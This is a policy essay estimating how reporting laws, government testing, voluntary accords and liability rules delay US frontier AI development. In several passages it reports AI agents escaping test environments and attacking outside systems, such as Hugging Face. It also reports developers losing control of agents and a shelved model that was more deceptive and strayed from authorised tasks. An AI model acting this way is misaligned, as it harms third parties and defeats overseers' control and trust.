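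An exercise like this can identify tasks that officials forgot and show how much an estimate depends on its assumptions, but it can't measure how long the work takes because the language models had no records from companies that had done it. Agreement among the models would be weak evidence, since they learned from much the same text. Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic" but concludes that the official ones are probably too low. However, ChatGPT's figure for the Commerce Department rule is below the official one. Most of the exercise also concerns privacy rules for tens of thousands of ordinary businesses, so it is of little use for estimating the burden on a handful of frontier developers.

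Even the highest of these figures, $815,500 a year, is tiny for a frontier developer. It is about 0.003 percent of $25 billion, the low end of Alexander's forecast of the cost of training GPT-6. Under the earlier conversion from training costs to time, that means a delay of 7 to 15 minutes. If the true cost were a hundred times higher, the delay would be 12 to 25 hours. Alexander's estimate of 1 to 2 percent is much higher because it covers more than paperwork.

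### The first year under SB 53

AI progress didn't visibly slow after California passed SB 53. Ziosi describes striking advances in mathematics and coding over the following year. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as in a baseline period that ended in October 2025, a month after the governor signed the law. AI's growing help with research is a far more likely cause of that speedup than the law, so simply comparing progress before and after the law would give a misleading estimate of its effect.

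SB 53's effect is hard to isolate because the law covers all the large American developers at the frontier, leaving no similar American developers to compare them with. Chinese companies make a poor comparison group because they have fewer chips and borrow from American models. Other policies also affected release dates. CSIS notes that in June 2026 the federal government blocked non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Release dates are also too irregular to show a loss of a few days a year. Evidence from the law's first year makes a drastic slowdown unlikely, but it isn't enough to distinguish between no effect and a loss of a few percent.

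A better test would compare companies that had already published safety frameworks with companies that had none, since the law required bigger changes from the second group. The result would still be uncertain because there are so few companies.

### Different laws in different states

A common objection is that developers will face a patchwork of state laws, each with its own definitions, forms and deadlines. The Trump administration set up a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 it asked Congress to override them. According to Brookings, OpenAI and Google didn't oppose SB 53 but stressed the need for a single federal standard.

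CSIS finds that legislators in different states have so far converged on similar duties for frontier AI companies, and California and New York use the same definition of catastrophic risk. A company can write one framework for both states and meet the shorter deadline. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule, if one is adopted. Even if all 50 states required separate reports, and each state's took the 1,140 hours a year that Claude estimated for the federal rule, the total would be 57,000 hours a year, the work of fewer than 30 full-time staff.

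Conflicting requirements would slow companies more than repeated ones. Illinois has already gone further than California by requiring outside evaluations, and New York's regulator can write additional rules. If two states demanded different tests before a company could use a model internally, the company would have to run both, and the delay could grow from minutes to weeks. The patchwork objection is therefore weak against today's reporting duties, but it would be stronger against requirements that states might add later. It also supports a single national reporting law, which would remove the duplication without losing the information.

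### Secrets and candour

Chamber of Progress also argued that publication would help competitors and attackers. It said that even a description of what a company has withheld might reveal its strategy. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records requests. Chinese developers can probably learn more by using a released model than by reading a summary of its risk tests.

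A leak from the state's own files could do more harm, because they may describe models that nobody outside the company has seen. The law limits access to officials with a specific need to know, but an emergency-management office may have little experience keeping out foreign intelligence services.

Reporting duties could also make employees less frank. Large developers must send the state a summary of any internal-use assessment they make, but Gluck notes that neither California nor New York prescribes particular tests. A company that feared a lawsuit could assess less, which would make development less safe, or have lawyers edit what its researchers write, which would slow development. SB 53 also encourages frankness by protecting whistleblowers and excusing mistaken statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Neither side of the debate has produced evidence on which effect is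 larger.

### When a report leads to action

A duty to report might be a small burden in itself but still cause a long delay if a regulator responded by stopping the developer's work. A partial test came in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. But California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The EU's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches might have covered it. No deadline would have helped at first, because OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

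California subpoenaed OpenAI anyway, as *California Subpoenas OpenAI Over AI Cybersecurity Risks* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in early October, and in November it sued under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI officials told the state they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and then withheld the details. OpenAI replies that it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. The state is seeking an injunction, which would affect the critical path if it restricted how OpenAI tests experimental models, though only at that company.

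SB 53 caused none of this. The attack had a victim outside OpenAI, and the state could sue under laws that long predate frontier AI. But the case supports the worry about candour, because a number OpenAI gave investigators now appears in a lawsuit against it.

California may soon pair incident reporting with a power to intervene. In August, OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In November, the state published recommendations that are not yet law but would widen incident reporting and let officials order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

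If these proposals became law, the expected delay from a reporting duty would include the chance that a report leads to a halt, multiplied by the halt's length. If, for illustration, wider reporting raised the yearly chance of a 30-day halt by five percentage points, the expected delay would be a day and a half a year, more than a hundred times the 7 to 15 minutes for paperwork. Opponents are right to count this delay, but they should also count the delays that reporting might prevent, since an early warning could avert an accident after which the government halted every developer for months. Legislators can also require reports without creating a power to halt, as California did in 2025.

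## Testing and approval before a model is released

Reporting duties leave a developer free to carry on working. A testing requirement can make it wait, either for results or for permission. The length of the wait depends on what kind of testing a rule requires, and people use the word for at least five arrangements:

- In a developer's own checks, company staff look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking, and for bad behaviour, such as deceiving users. The company decides what counts as passing.
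- In an outside evaluation, an independent group such as METR runs its own tests with whatever access the company grants.
- Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company with much the same access as an employee, so they can follow a model through training and internal use.
- With government access for a fixed period, officials examine an unreleased model for a set number of days but can't forbid its release.
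- Under an approval system, a developer needs an authority's consent to release a model, or the authority can order its withdrawal.

In 2024 the policy analyst Claudia Wilson argued that safety testing was cheap. Her financial case looks stronger now because training costs have risen so much. But AI now advances more in a month than it did in 2024, so a delay of the same length means more lost progress.

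Politicians have used the China argument even against sharing test results. President Biden had ordered frontier developers to send their test results to the federal government, and Trump rescinded the order within hours of taking office in January 2025. According to *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), Trump presented the requirement as a threat to innovation and to the lead over China. But sending officials the results of tests that a company has already run adds only a little paperwork and doesn't delay the release.

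### What has to wait

A check before release delays customers' access but not research, because training has finished and staff can keep using the model. Checks before internal use do delay research, and the earlier estimate of three to six weeks a year for these assumed that researchers needed each new model to build the next. If they could use the previous model and lost only a quarter of their progress during the check, the delay would be five to 11 days a year.

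The timing of a check also determines which dangers it can catch. A check at release can catch a model that would help a customer break into a bank, but it comes too late for a model that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached outside systems from evaluation environments, and that Meta has disclosed a testing incident too. The check most likely to have prevented these incidents is one early enough to interrupt research. This gives some support to the reply that measures which barely slow progress do so because they do little.

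Early checks need not interrupt a developer's work for long. The developer can test partly trained versions of a model while training continues, and can let a few researchers use the finished model under close monitoring while others complete the tests.

### Calculating the expected delay

Besides the time the tests take, a developer risks failing them and having to repair the model. The average delay is:

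expected delay = t + p × r

Here t is the number of days of testing on the critical path, p is the probability that the model fails, and r is the number of days the repair takes.

Suppose officials get 30 days to test a model and the company's own tests also take 30 days. The officials' tests add no delay if both groups test at the same time, and 30 days if the officials start after the company finishes. A 10 percent chance that the officials find a fault that takes 90 days to repair adds 9 days on average, so the expected delay is 9 days if the tests run at the same time and 39 days if they run in sequence. If a repaired model must go through the officials' 30 days of testing again, with the same chance of failing, the 39 days becomes about 43.

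This sum should include only repairs that the rule causes. If the company would have found and repaired the same fault before release anyway, the government's test adds nothing to the sum.

Repairs delay a model by nine days on average, but nine models in ten need no repair and the tenth loses 90 days. That is three-quarters of a four-month lead if the repair delays research as well as release. But a failed test stops only one company. If its closest American rival is 20 days behind and passes, the country loses 20 days instead of 90, and the average delay from repairs falls from nine days to two. A queue at the testing agency would be worse for the country than an occasional failure, since it would delay every American developer.

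### The June 2026 executive order

In May 2026, Trump was due to sign an order on government testing, with company executives present. He cancelled the event because he didn't want to get in the way of the country's lead over China, Newsday reported. He signed a revised order on 2 June. The main change was to how long the government could have access to a model before its release. The draft had allowed up to 90 days and the companies had asked for 14, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The final order allowed 30. Politico called the cut a victory for the industry, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

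The order directed the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that developers could then ask whether an unreleased model was capable enough to qualify for review. Participation was voluntary, and the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed in May to let CAISI evaluate early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

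The delay to releases under the 90-day draft would have depended on whether officials tested the model at the same time as the company. The table again assumes the company's own tests take 30 days, and it leaves out time for repairs.

| Length of government access | Delay if officials test alongside the company | Delay if officials start afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0 days | 14 days |
| 30 days | 0 days | 30 days |
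| 90 days | 60 days | 90 days |

The cut from 90 days to 30 therefore saved up to 60 days per release. A further cut to 14 days would have saved no time for a company that let officials start early, so the companies' request for 14 days is hard to justify on grounds of speed unless they expected officials to start late.

All these delays would affect public access and sales. The order had no direct effect on research, because developers could still use their models internally during the 30 days. Even the public's wait would have been small for Anthropic's Mythos, the model whose hacking ability prompted the order, because officials could have tested it while Anthropic was already holding it back from general release. Fortune (2026) reported that by 2 June the company was adding 150 organisations to a small group of trusted users.

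Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Their praise is weak evidence that they expected it to be little burden, since companies have reasons to be polite to a government that can hurt them, as it soon hurt Anthropic.

### Two interventions in June

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could restore them 19 days later, on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) in the legal publication Lawfare. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, says the measure began as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5.

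The withdrawal interrupted sales and public access. It may also have slowed research, because a ban on foreigners could extend to a company's own foreign employees. If all of Anthropic's research staff had lost access to the models for the 19 days, and their research had slowed by a quarter as a result, the company would have lost about five days of progress. The actual loss was probably smaller, because the ban was aimed at foreigners and the company could still use earlier models.

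This was a recall of a released model, so it is weak evidence of how much routine testing slows progress. If officials had raised their concern during a fixed access period, Anthropic could have dealt with it before customers depended on the product. That assumes the concern was really about safety. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that it wasn't, and connects the withdrawal to the administration's long quarrel with Anthropic over military use of Claude. Testing would not have prevented a withdrawal made for that reason.

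The second intervention concerned OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June the company confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first offer the model only to a limited number of organisations vetted by federal officials, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). This delayed general access and most sales, but the restriction didn't apply to OpenAI's own researchers.

Stratfor, a firm that analyses political risk, warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals develop models and sell them abroad. The warning about sales is more convincing, because a foreign company that can't buy GPT-5.6 may build its products on a Chinese open-weight model and stay with it. The United States would then lose customers and influence, but its best models would be less capable only if the lost income reduced research.

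### Checks that companies impose on themselves

The longest delay to a release in these cases came from a company's own tests. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported in late September that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

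OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If it replaced the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, customers waited less than two months for a new flagship. The early release also suggests that shelving the earlier model didn't stop research, although OpenAI separately paused some training that autumn. In terms of the formula, GPT-6.1 Astra failed its test and the repair was a new model, which OpenAI may already have been working on.

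OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Reviewers consider a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for the next step. In its November statement *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company said its stricter requirements were slowing releases. The review before staff use matters more for the US lead because it can delay research.

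OpenAI chose these delays itself, so they can't be counted as delays caused by a law. They do show that a developer sometimes considers a delay worthwhile even when competition is strong. A law requiring similar reviews would add little delay at OpenAI and more at a company that doesn't already do them. It would also reduce the commercial disadvantage of caution, because an American rival could no longer gain by skipping the review.

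Anthropic has gone further in admitting outsiders. In September it promised independent evaluators permanent access, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). Its chief executive reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that they had started work by November, with access like that of employees. Such evaluators don't add a separate waiting period, but they take up some staff time and add a security risk because more people can see unreleased work.

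METR interviewed only a small number of employees for its assessment of Anthropic, which suggests that embedded evaluators place a light burden on a company. They could even shorten the tests before a release, since they would already know the model and have the working access that other outsiders must set up each time. The main doubt is whether evaluators who depend on a company's cooperation will publish findings that embarrass it.

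### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. The document is very short and sets out four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models, as Mascellino describes:

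- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that prevent it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

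The accord doesn't give the government a period of access or the power to block a model. The auditor assesses a company's controls rather than each new model, and can do so while research continues. The accord therefore adds almost nothing to t in the formula, though it could add some repair time if a board committee held a model back until staff fixed a fault. It could also affect research more directly than a release test does, because its controls apply during training.

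The signatories promised to take these steps but accepted no new legal duties. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned to appoint someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

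The accord weakens the argument that outside audits would make America lose the AI race to China. Trump endorsed them for every leading American developer about two weeks after insisting that America had to stay ahead, so he presumably doesn't accept that argument. At the same meeting Amodei said, "we can win safely", according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Opponents can still object to making the steps compulsory, but they would have to object to enforcement or later additions, because the audits would take no longer if the law required them than if developers had only promised them.

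### A power to block releases

Amodei has argued since June that promises and transparency laws aren't enough. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wants governments to require rigorous testing, as they do for cars, aircraft and drugs, and to block or reverse the release of models that fail. The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks and bring in outside evaluators. The Decoder, a news site, explains that the evaluators could have no financial ties to the developer, and that a system of ratings and assignments would keep companies from choosing the most lenient one.

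A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress was more cautious. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. According to The Next Web, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Amodei wrote in his November essay that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes that passage with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

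Requiring the government to get a court order makes a large difference to speed. Under the draft bill, a developer could release a model unless the government persuaded a judge to stop it, so most models would not have to wait for permission. If courts blocked one model in a hundred for 90 days, for example, the average delay would be less than a day. An approval system makes every developer wait for permission, so a slow or understaffed agency delays every model.

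The disadvantage is that officials might not be ready in time. They would need to understand the model, gather evidence and convince a judge that the danger was imminent, perhaps while customers were already using it. A company could still withdraw a model kept on its own machines, but a court order would achieve very little if the weights had been published, because anyone might have a copy. Giving officials access for a short period before release would allow them time to prepare a case, and would not delay the release if it ran alongside the company's own tests.

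### Lost revenue and user feedback

A delayed release could slow research indirectly by reducing a developer's income, part of which it spends on computing power. If a developer released three models a year and each raised its income by 20 percent, delaying each by 30 days would reduce its income that year by about 4 percent. If it cut its computing power by the same share, it would fall about 7 to 13 days behind, based on Alexander's exchange rate.

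The worry about revenue is therefore worth taking seriously, but the estimate assumes that the tests run one after another and that the company can't borrow. Running the tests in parallel would avoid the loss altogether. Frontier developers also spend investors' money as well as their own earnings, and Basu notes that in September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding. Investors might offer less if they expected long or unpredictable delays, but a known 30-day wait seems unlikely to deter many of them.

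The effect of losing user feedback is harder to quantify. Millions of customers try things that no tester thought of, and developers learn from this which faults to repair and which skills to improve. During a delay, the developer lacks this information about the new model but still learns from users of the previous one, its own staff and any trusted customers with early access, as with Mythos and GPT-5.6. Those groups aren't a random sample, and banks and large software companies will report different problems from schoolteachers or people writing in Hindi. For AI research, though, the developer's own programmers are probably the most useful testers, and they can keep using the model while a check delays its release.

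### Licensing without published rules

After the June interventions, critics from quite different political camps concluded that the government had created a licensing system without admitting it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank generally friendly to the technology industry, makes this argument in *What Should Be Done* (2026). In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the progressive Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

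Companies and officials agreed on the framework at a White House meeting in early August, but the administration decided not to publish it, according to Fortune (2026). On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for its release in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The Information reported that the administration was still refusing in early November. In Lawfare, Conner points out that the public doesn't know which models the framework covers or who may read it. It is also unclear whether developers may share their models with foreign governments, such as Britain's, whose testers examine frontier models alongside CAISI.

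Secrecy can make an otherwise undemanding test a burden. A developer can run its own tests alongside the government's only if it knows in advance whether the model qualifies, what officials will want and when they will finish. A company outside the White House meetings may know none of this, which puts smaller developers at a disadvantage. A 30-day limit also gives developers little certainty if officials can still ask for a restricted release after it ends. The government's case-by-case decisions have created major uncertainty, according to Axios, and by late June some people in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation, as PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported.

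The worry about hidden licensing is therefore well founded, but it isn't an argument against testing itself. The Commerce Department used export controls to remove Anthropic's models, and it would keep that power without the testing framework. A law could limit official discretion by stating which models it covers, how long officials have and what happens if they miss the deadline. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) makes the opposite criticism of the June order, that it leaves participation voluntary. A compulsory test with a published deadline could well delay developers less than a voluntary one whose rules they can't see.

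The government has a reason to keep its hacking tests secret: developers could train their models to pass published tests, and attackers might learn from the tasks. But it could publish the framework's deadlines, the criteria for which models are covered, and a right of appeal without revealing the tests.

Opponents may reply that officials can still lengthen the time limit in a published rule, and the May draft supports their concern because it gave officials three times as long as the final order. If Congress wrote the 30-day limit into law, officials couldn't lengthen it without another vote in Congress.

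## Liability for harm

Under liability rules, a developer can train and release a model whenever it likes, without asking permission, but it may have to pay if the model harms someone. Any delay comes from what the developer does to avoid paying.

### Laws that already apply

American courts can already use four legal tools against AI developers, all of them older than the technology:

- Negligence makes a developer pay if it failed to take reasonable care and someone suffered harm as a result.
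- Strict liability makes a developer pay for harm even if it was careful. Courts mostly apply it to defective products and unusually dangerous activities.
- Statutory fines punish the breach of a particular law, whether or not anyone was hurt.
- An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging negligence, strict liability, deceptive trade practices and public nuisance, an old legal term for conduct that endangers the public at large. The state wants damages, an injunction and fines of up to $10,000 per violation, as PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports. Negligence clearly applies to software companies. It is less clear whether strict liability covers a chatbot's answers, because courts developed it with physical goods in mind and an answer may not count as a defective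 product.

Liability also covers models that a developer hasn't released, so the victim of an attack like the one on Hugging Face can sue.

### How developers respond

A developer that expects to pay for accidents can take more care, for example by testing more or isolating its experiments better. It can also buy insurance, keep a risky product off the market, or move its researchers to less dangerous work. Insurance costs only money. Withholding a product costs revenue, but the developer can still use the model internally. Taking more care or moving researchers is more likely to slow development of the next model.

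In principle, these delays are limited because a company has no financial reason to spend more on precautions than it expects to save in damages. An approval agency can hold up a harmless model for 90 days, but under liability a company would wait that long only if it expected the wait to save more in damages than it cost. Liability should therefore cause little delay for safe models and much more for dangerous ones, provided that the damages developers expect to pay roughly match the harm they risk causing.

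### Pricing a trillion-dollar accident

Suppose a developer's models have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is:

1/10,000 × $1 trillion = $100 million a year

The $100 million is 0.4 percent of $25 billion, Alexander's low figure for training GPT-6. If the developer spends $25 billion a year on training and takes the $100 million from that budget, it falls 15 to 30 hours behind, using the earlier conversion.

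However, no developer could pay $1 trillion. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court might award. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion. A company with that much to lose would expect to pay only $13 million a year for the same risk, and victims or taxpayers would bear the rest.

| Yearly chance of a $1 trillion accident | Expected damage per year | Delay if the developer could pay in full | Delay if it could pay only $131 billion |
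|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | 15 to 30 hours | 2 to 4 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | 6 to 12 days | 20 to 40 hours |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | 53 to 107 days | 8 to 16 days |

The last column is probably too low, because bankruptcy would also cost the owners their future profits. The delays are calculated as if the developer only sets the money aside. If it could halve the risk cheaply, it would do so and fall less far behind.

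Nobody knows which row is right. At 1 in 100, full liability would use up much of a four-month lead. But the developer would then be imposing $10 billion of expected damage on other people every year, so the delay would be hard to call a waste.

### Why insurers may refuse

An insurer might turn down the trillion-dollar risk even for a premium well above $100 million. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. He puts the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers, the money they hold beyond what they expect to owe, at around $1.1 trillion. A trillion-dollar accident would use up nearly all of it. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic warns investors that a catastrophe could exceed the insurance industry's capacity, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing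 admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

As EconoFact explains, insurers also lack the reliable data on AI incidents they need to set a price, and they fear that the losses could be extremely high. An insurer that charged for a risk of 1 in 10,000 when the true risk was 1 in 100 would collect a hundredth of what it needed to cover claims.

Much smaller risks are already hard to insure. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits. Semafor reports that the size of the cover was disputed. A company that has raised $60 billion can insure itself this way, but a hospital or a small software firm can't. The shortage of insurance may therefore slow the adoption of AI more than it slows frontier research.

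Uncertain legal standards can also lead a cautious developer to take precautions that no court would have demanded. Negligence depends on what counts as reasonable care, and there is little established practice for a system that can attack other companies on its own. The developer might even be sued for being cautious. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a CBS News report of a separate suit that accuses four developers of illegally agreeing to slow down.

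### Evidence from manufacturing and medicine

The evidence that liability reduces innovation is mixed. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared American manufacturers with different expected liability costs. Higher liability was associated with more product innovation when these costs were low to moderate, and with less only when they were very high. At the average level in the sample, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by about 15 percent, probably because firms looked for safer designs.

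In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) studied a sudden rise in the legal risk facing American companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. They compared the change in patenting in the affected technologies with the change in technologies that the new risk didn't affect. Patenting fell sharply in implants, the field of the suppliers' customers, but didn't change significantly in polymers, the suppliers' own field.

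The same economists also studied laws that limit what patients can win in malpractice suits against doctors. Medical device patents fell by 14 percent in the states that adopted these limits, according to *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?* (Crotti, 2016). The fall was clearest in fields with many malpractice claims, such as surgery and orthopaedics. This suggests that liability does not always hold innovation back. Doctors who face more lawsuits presumably have more reason to buy safer devices, which gives manufacturers more reason to invent them.

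These studies make it hard to argue that more liability always slows research, but they don't show that it wouldn't slow frontier AI development. A manufacturer can increase its research budget to work on safety, whereas an AI developer short of chips may have to take computing power away from its next model. Patent counts and research budgets are also poor measures of how quickly a company reaches a given capability.

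The implant result is a reason for caution about making suppliers liable. A polymer maker can stop selling to implant companies and still sell its material elsewhere. Similarly, a cloud computing company with many other customers might refuse to host a frontier developer if victims could sue the cloud company too. Nvidia would find it much harder to stop selling to AI developers, because they are its main market. A law could avoid this problem by making only the developer liable.

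### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California came close to passing a much tougher liability law in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, with penalties of up to 30 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, according to Wharton's *SB 53*. For a model trained with $25 billion of computing power, the maximum penalty would have been $7.5 billion.

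The threat of such a fine would have cost a careful developer much less than the fine itself. If the chance of paying the maximum was 1 percent a year, the expected cost was $75 million a year, equivalent to a delay of 11 to 23 hours. The bill's other requirements, such as outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, might well have taken more of the developer's researchers' time.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Its successor, SB 53, dropped these penalties and set a maximum of $1 million per violation. Wharton suggests this change happened both because many people who work on AI policy think catastrophes call for prevention rather than compensation afterwards, and because the sponsors wanted a bill that could pass.

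New York followed a similar path. The legislature's version of the RAISE Act allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, and the amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Fines this small can't noticeably slow a frontier developer, but they also give it little financial reason to change its behaviour. Ordinary lawsuits are the larger threat, and neither law rules them out.

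### A $1.5 billion settlement

Anthropic's copyright settlement gives some idea of how large a bill a frontier developer can absorb. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had sued it over pirated copies of their books. Anthropic had raised a total of $32 billion by the time a judge gave preliminary approval in 2025, according to Semafor, so the settlement was almost 5 percent of that total. Insurance covered only part of the bill, and Anthropic had to use some of its own funds.

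If the whole $1.5 billion settlement had come out of a $25 billion training budget, the loss would have equaled nine to 18 days of progress. No slowdown is visible, and METR's estimate that Anthropic doubled its pace covers the period after the settlement. By October 2026, $1.5 billion was just over 1 percent of the money the company had on hand.

The settlement shows that a well-funded developer can survive a large bill, but it is weaker evidence of how developers respond to the threat of one. Anthropic was paying for how it had obtained books, and it could settle without changing how it tests new models. The payment also did not end the litigation over books. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025) reported that a group of writers sued Anthropic and five other companies in December 2025.

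### Lawsuits that aim to stop development

Companies can't absorb an injunction in this way. On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). If they won, liability law would produce a pause.

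The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and later incidents, including an attempt to hack a university library. It also quotes the companies' leaders, including Amodei, who has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. The nonprofits say they have had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the dangers.

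The five defendants include nearly all the American developers at the frontier, so no domestic rival could make up for the lost time. Chinese developers aren't among the defendants, so a six-month halt would erase a four-month lead over them and most of an eight-month one. Even a 2 percent chance of such an order would mean an expected delay of almost four days, more than the paperwork under SB 53 is likely to cause in many years. The average is a poor guide, though, because the country would lose either no time or half a year.

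A complete halt seems unlikely because the judge would have to decide that developing frontier models is itself unlawful, and the companies would appeal. Florida has made a narrower request, that OpenAI develop no new models without outside oversight. That request had been pending since September when Claims Journal published *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* in mid-November 2026.

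The court could also grant part of what the nonprofits want. The complaint calls five practices unlawful, and banning them would have very different effects on the speed of AI progress. A ban on deploying systems that hack other people's computers would mostly require better containment. A ban on recursive self-improvement could slow progress drastically. On METR's estimates, Anthropic would fall from twice its earlier rate of progress to 1.2 times that rate without AI's help, and lose almost five months of progress every year. The loss would be much smaller if the ban applied only to AI systems that develop their successors without human involvement.

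Eight other states made a similar demand of OpenAI in October. They want a court to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. An order against OpenAI alone would slow the country's AI progress less, because OpenAI's American rivals could continue.

These suits are the strongest evidence that liability can substantially slow AI progress in the United States. They also show a risk in having no other rules. With little federal regulation of AI, states and private groups have turned to lawsuits, as Claims Journal notes. A legislature can choose a 30-day test or an audit that runs alongside research, but a judge has to work from the orders the parties request, and the nonprofits have requested a halt.

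### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Several proposals try to make developers face the cost of a catastrophe before it happens. Trout proposes making developers alone strictly liable, up to a fixed limit, for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders. Victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, developers would know the most they could owe, and suppliers would have no reason to withdraw.

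He would also require developers to insure against these accidents, ideally through a mutual insurer that they own. An insurer owned by a single developer wouldn't meet the requirement. The mutual could inspect its members, charge the riskier ones more and fund safety research that benefits them all. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has a stake in the idea, although other organisations funded his research.

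The premiums would probably cause little delay. Trout uses 2 to 3 percent of the amount insured as a rough average for American property and casualty insurance. At that rate, $20 billion of cover would cost $400 million to $600 million a year, which would delay a developer with a $25 billion training budget by two and a half to seven and a half days. Frontier AI might cost several times the average to insure, because so little is known about the risk.

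Critics of this approach point to insurers that charged too little to win customers or accepted box-ticking in place of real precautions. A single mutual insurer would have no competitors to undercut, but it might be lenient with the developers that own it. Some also worry that legislators would treat compulsory insurance as a substitute for direct safety rules.

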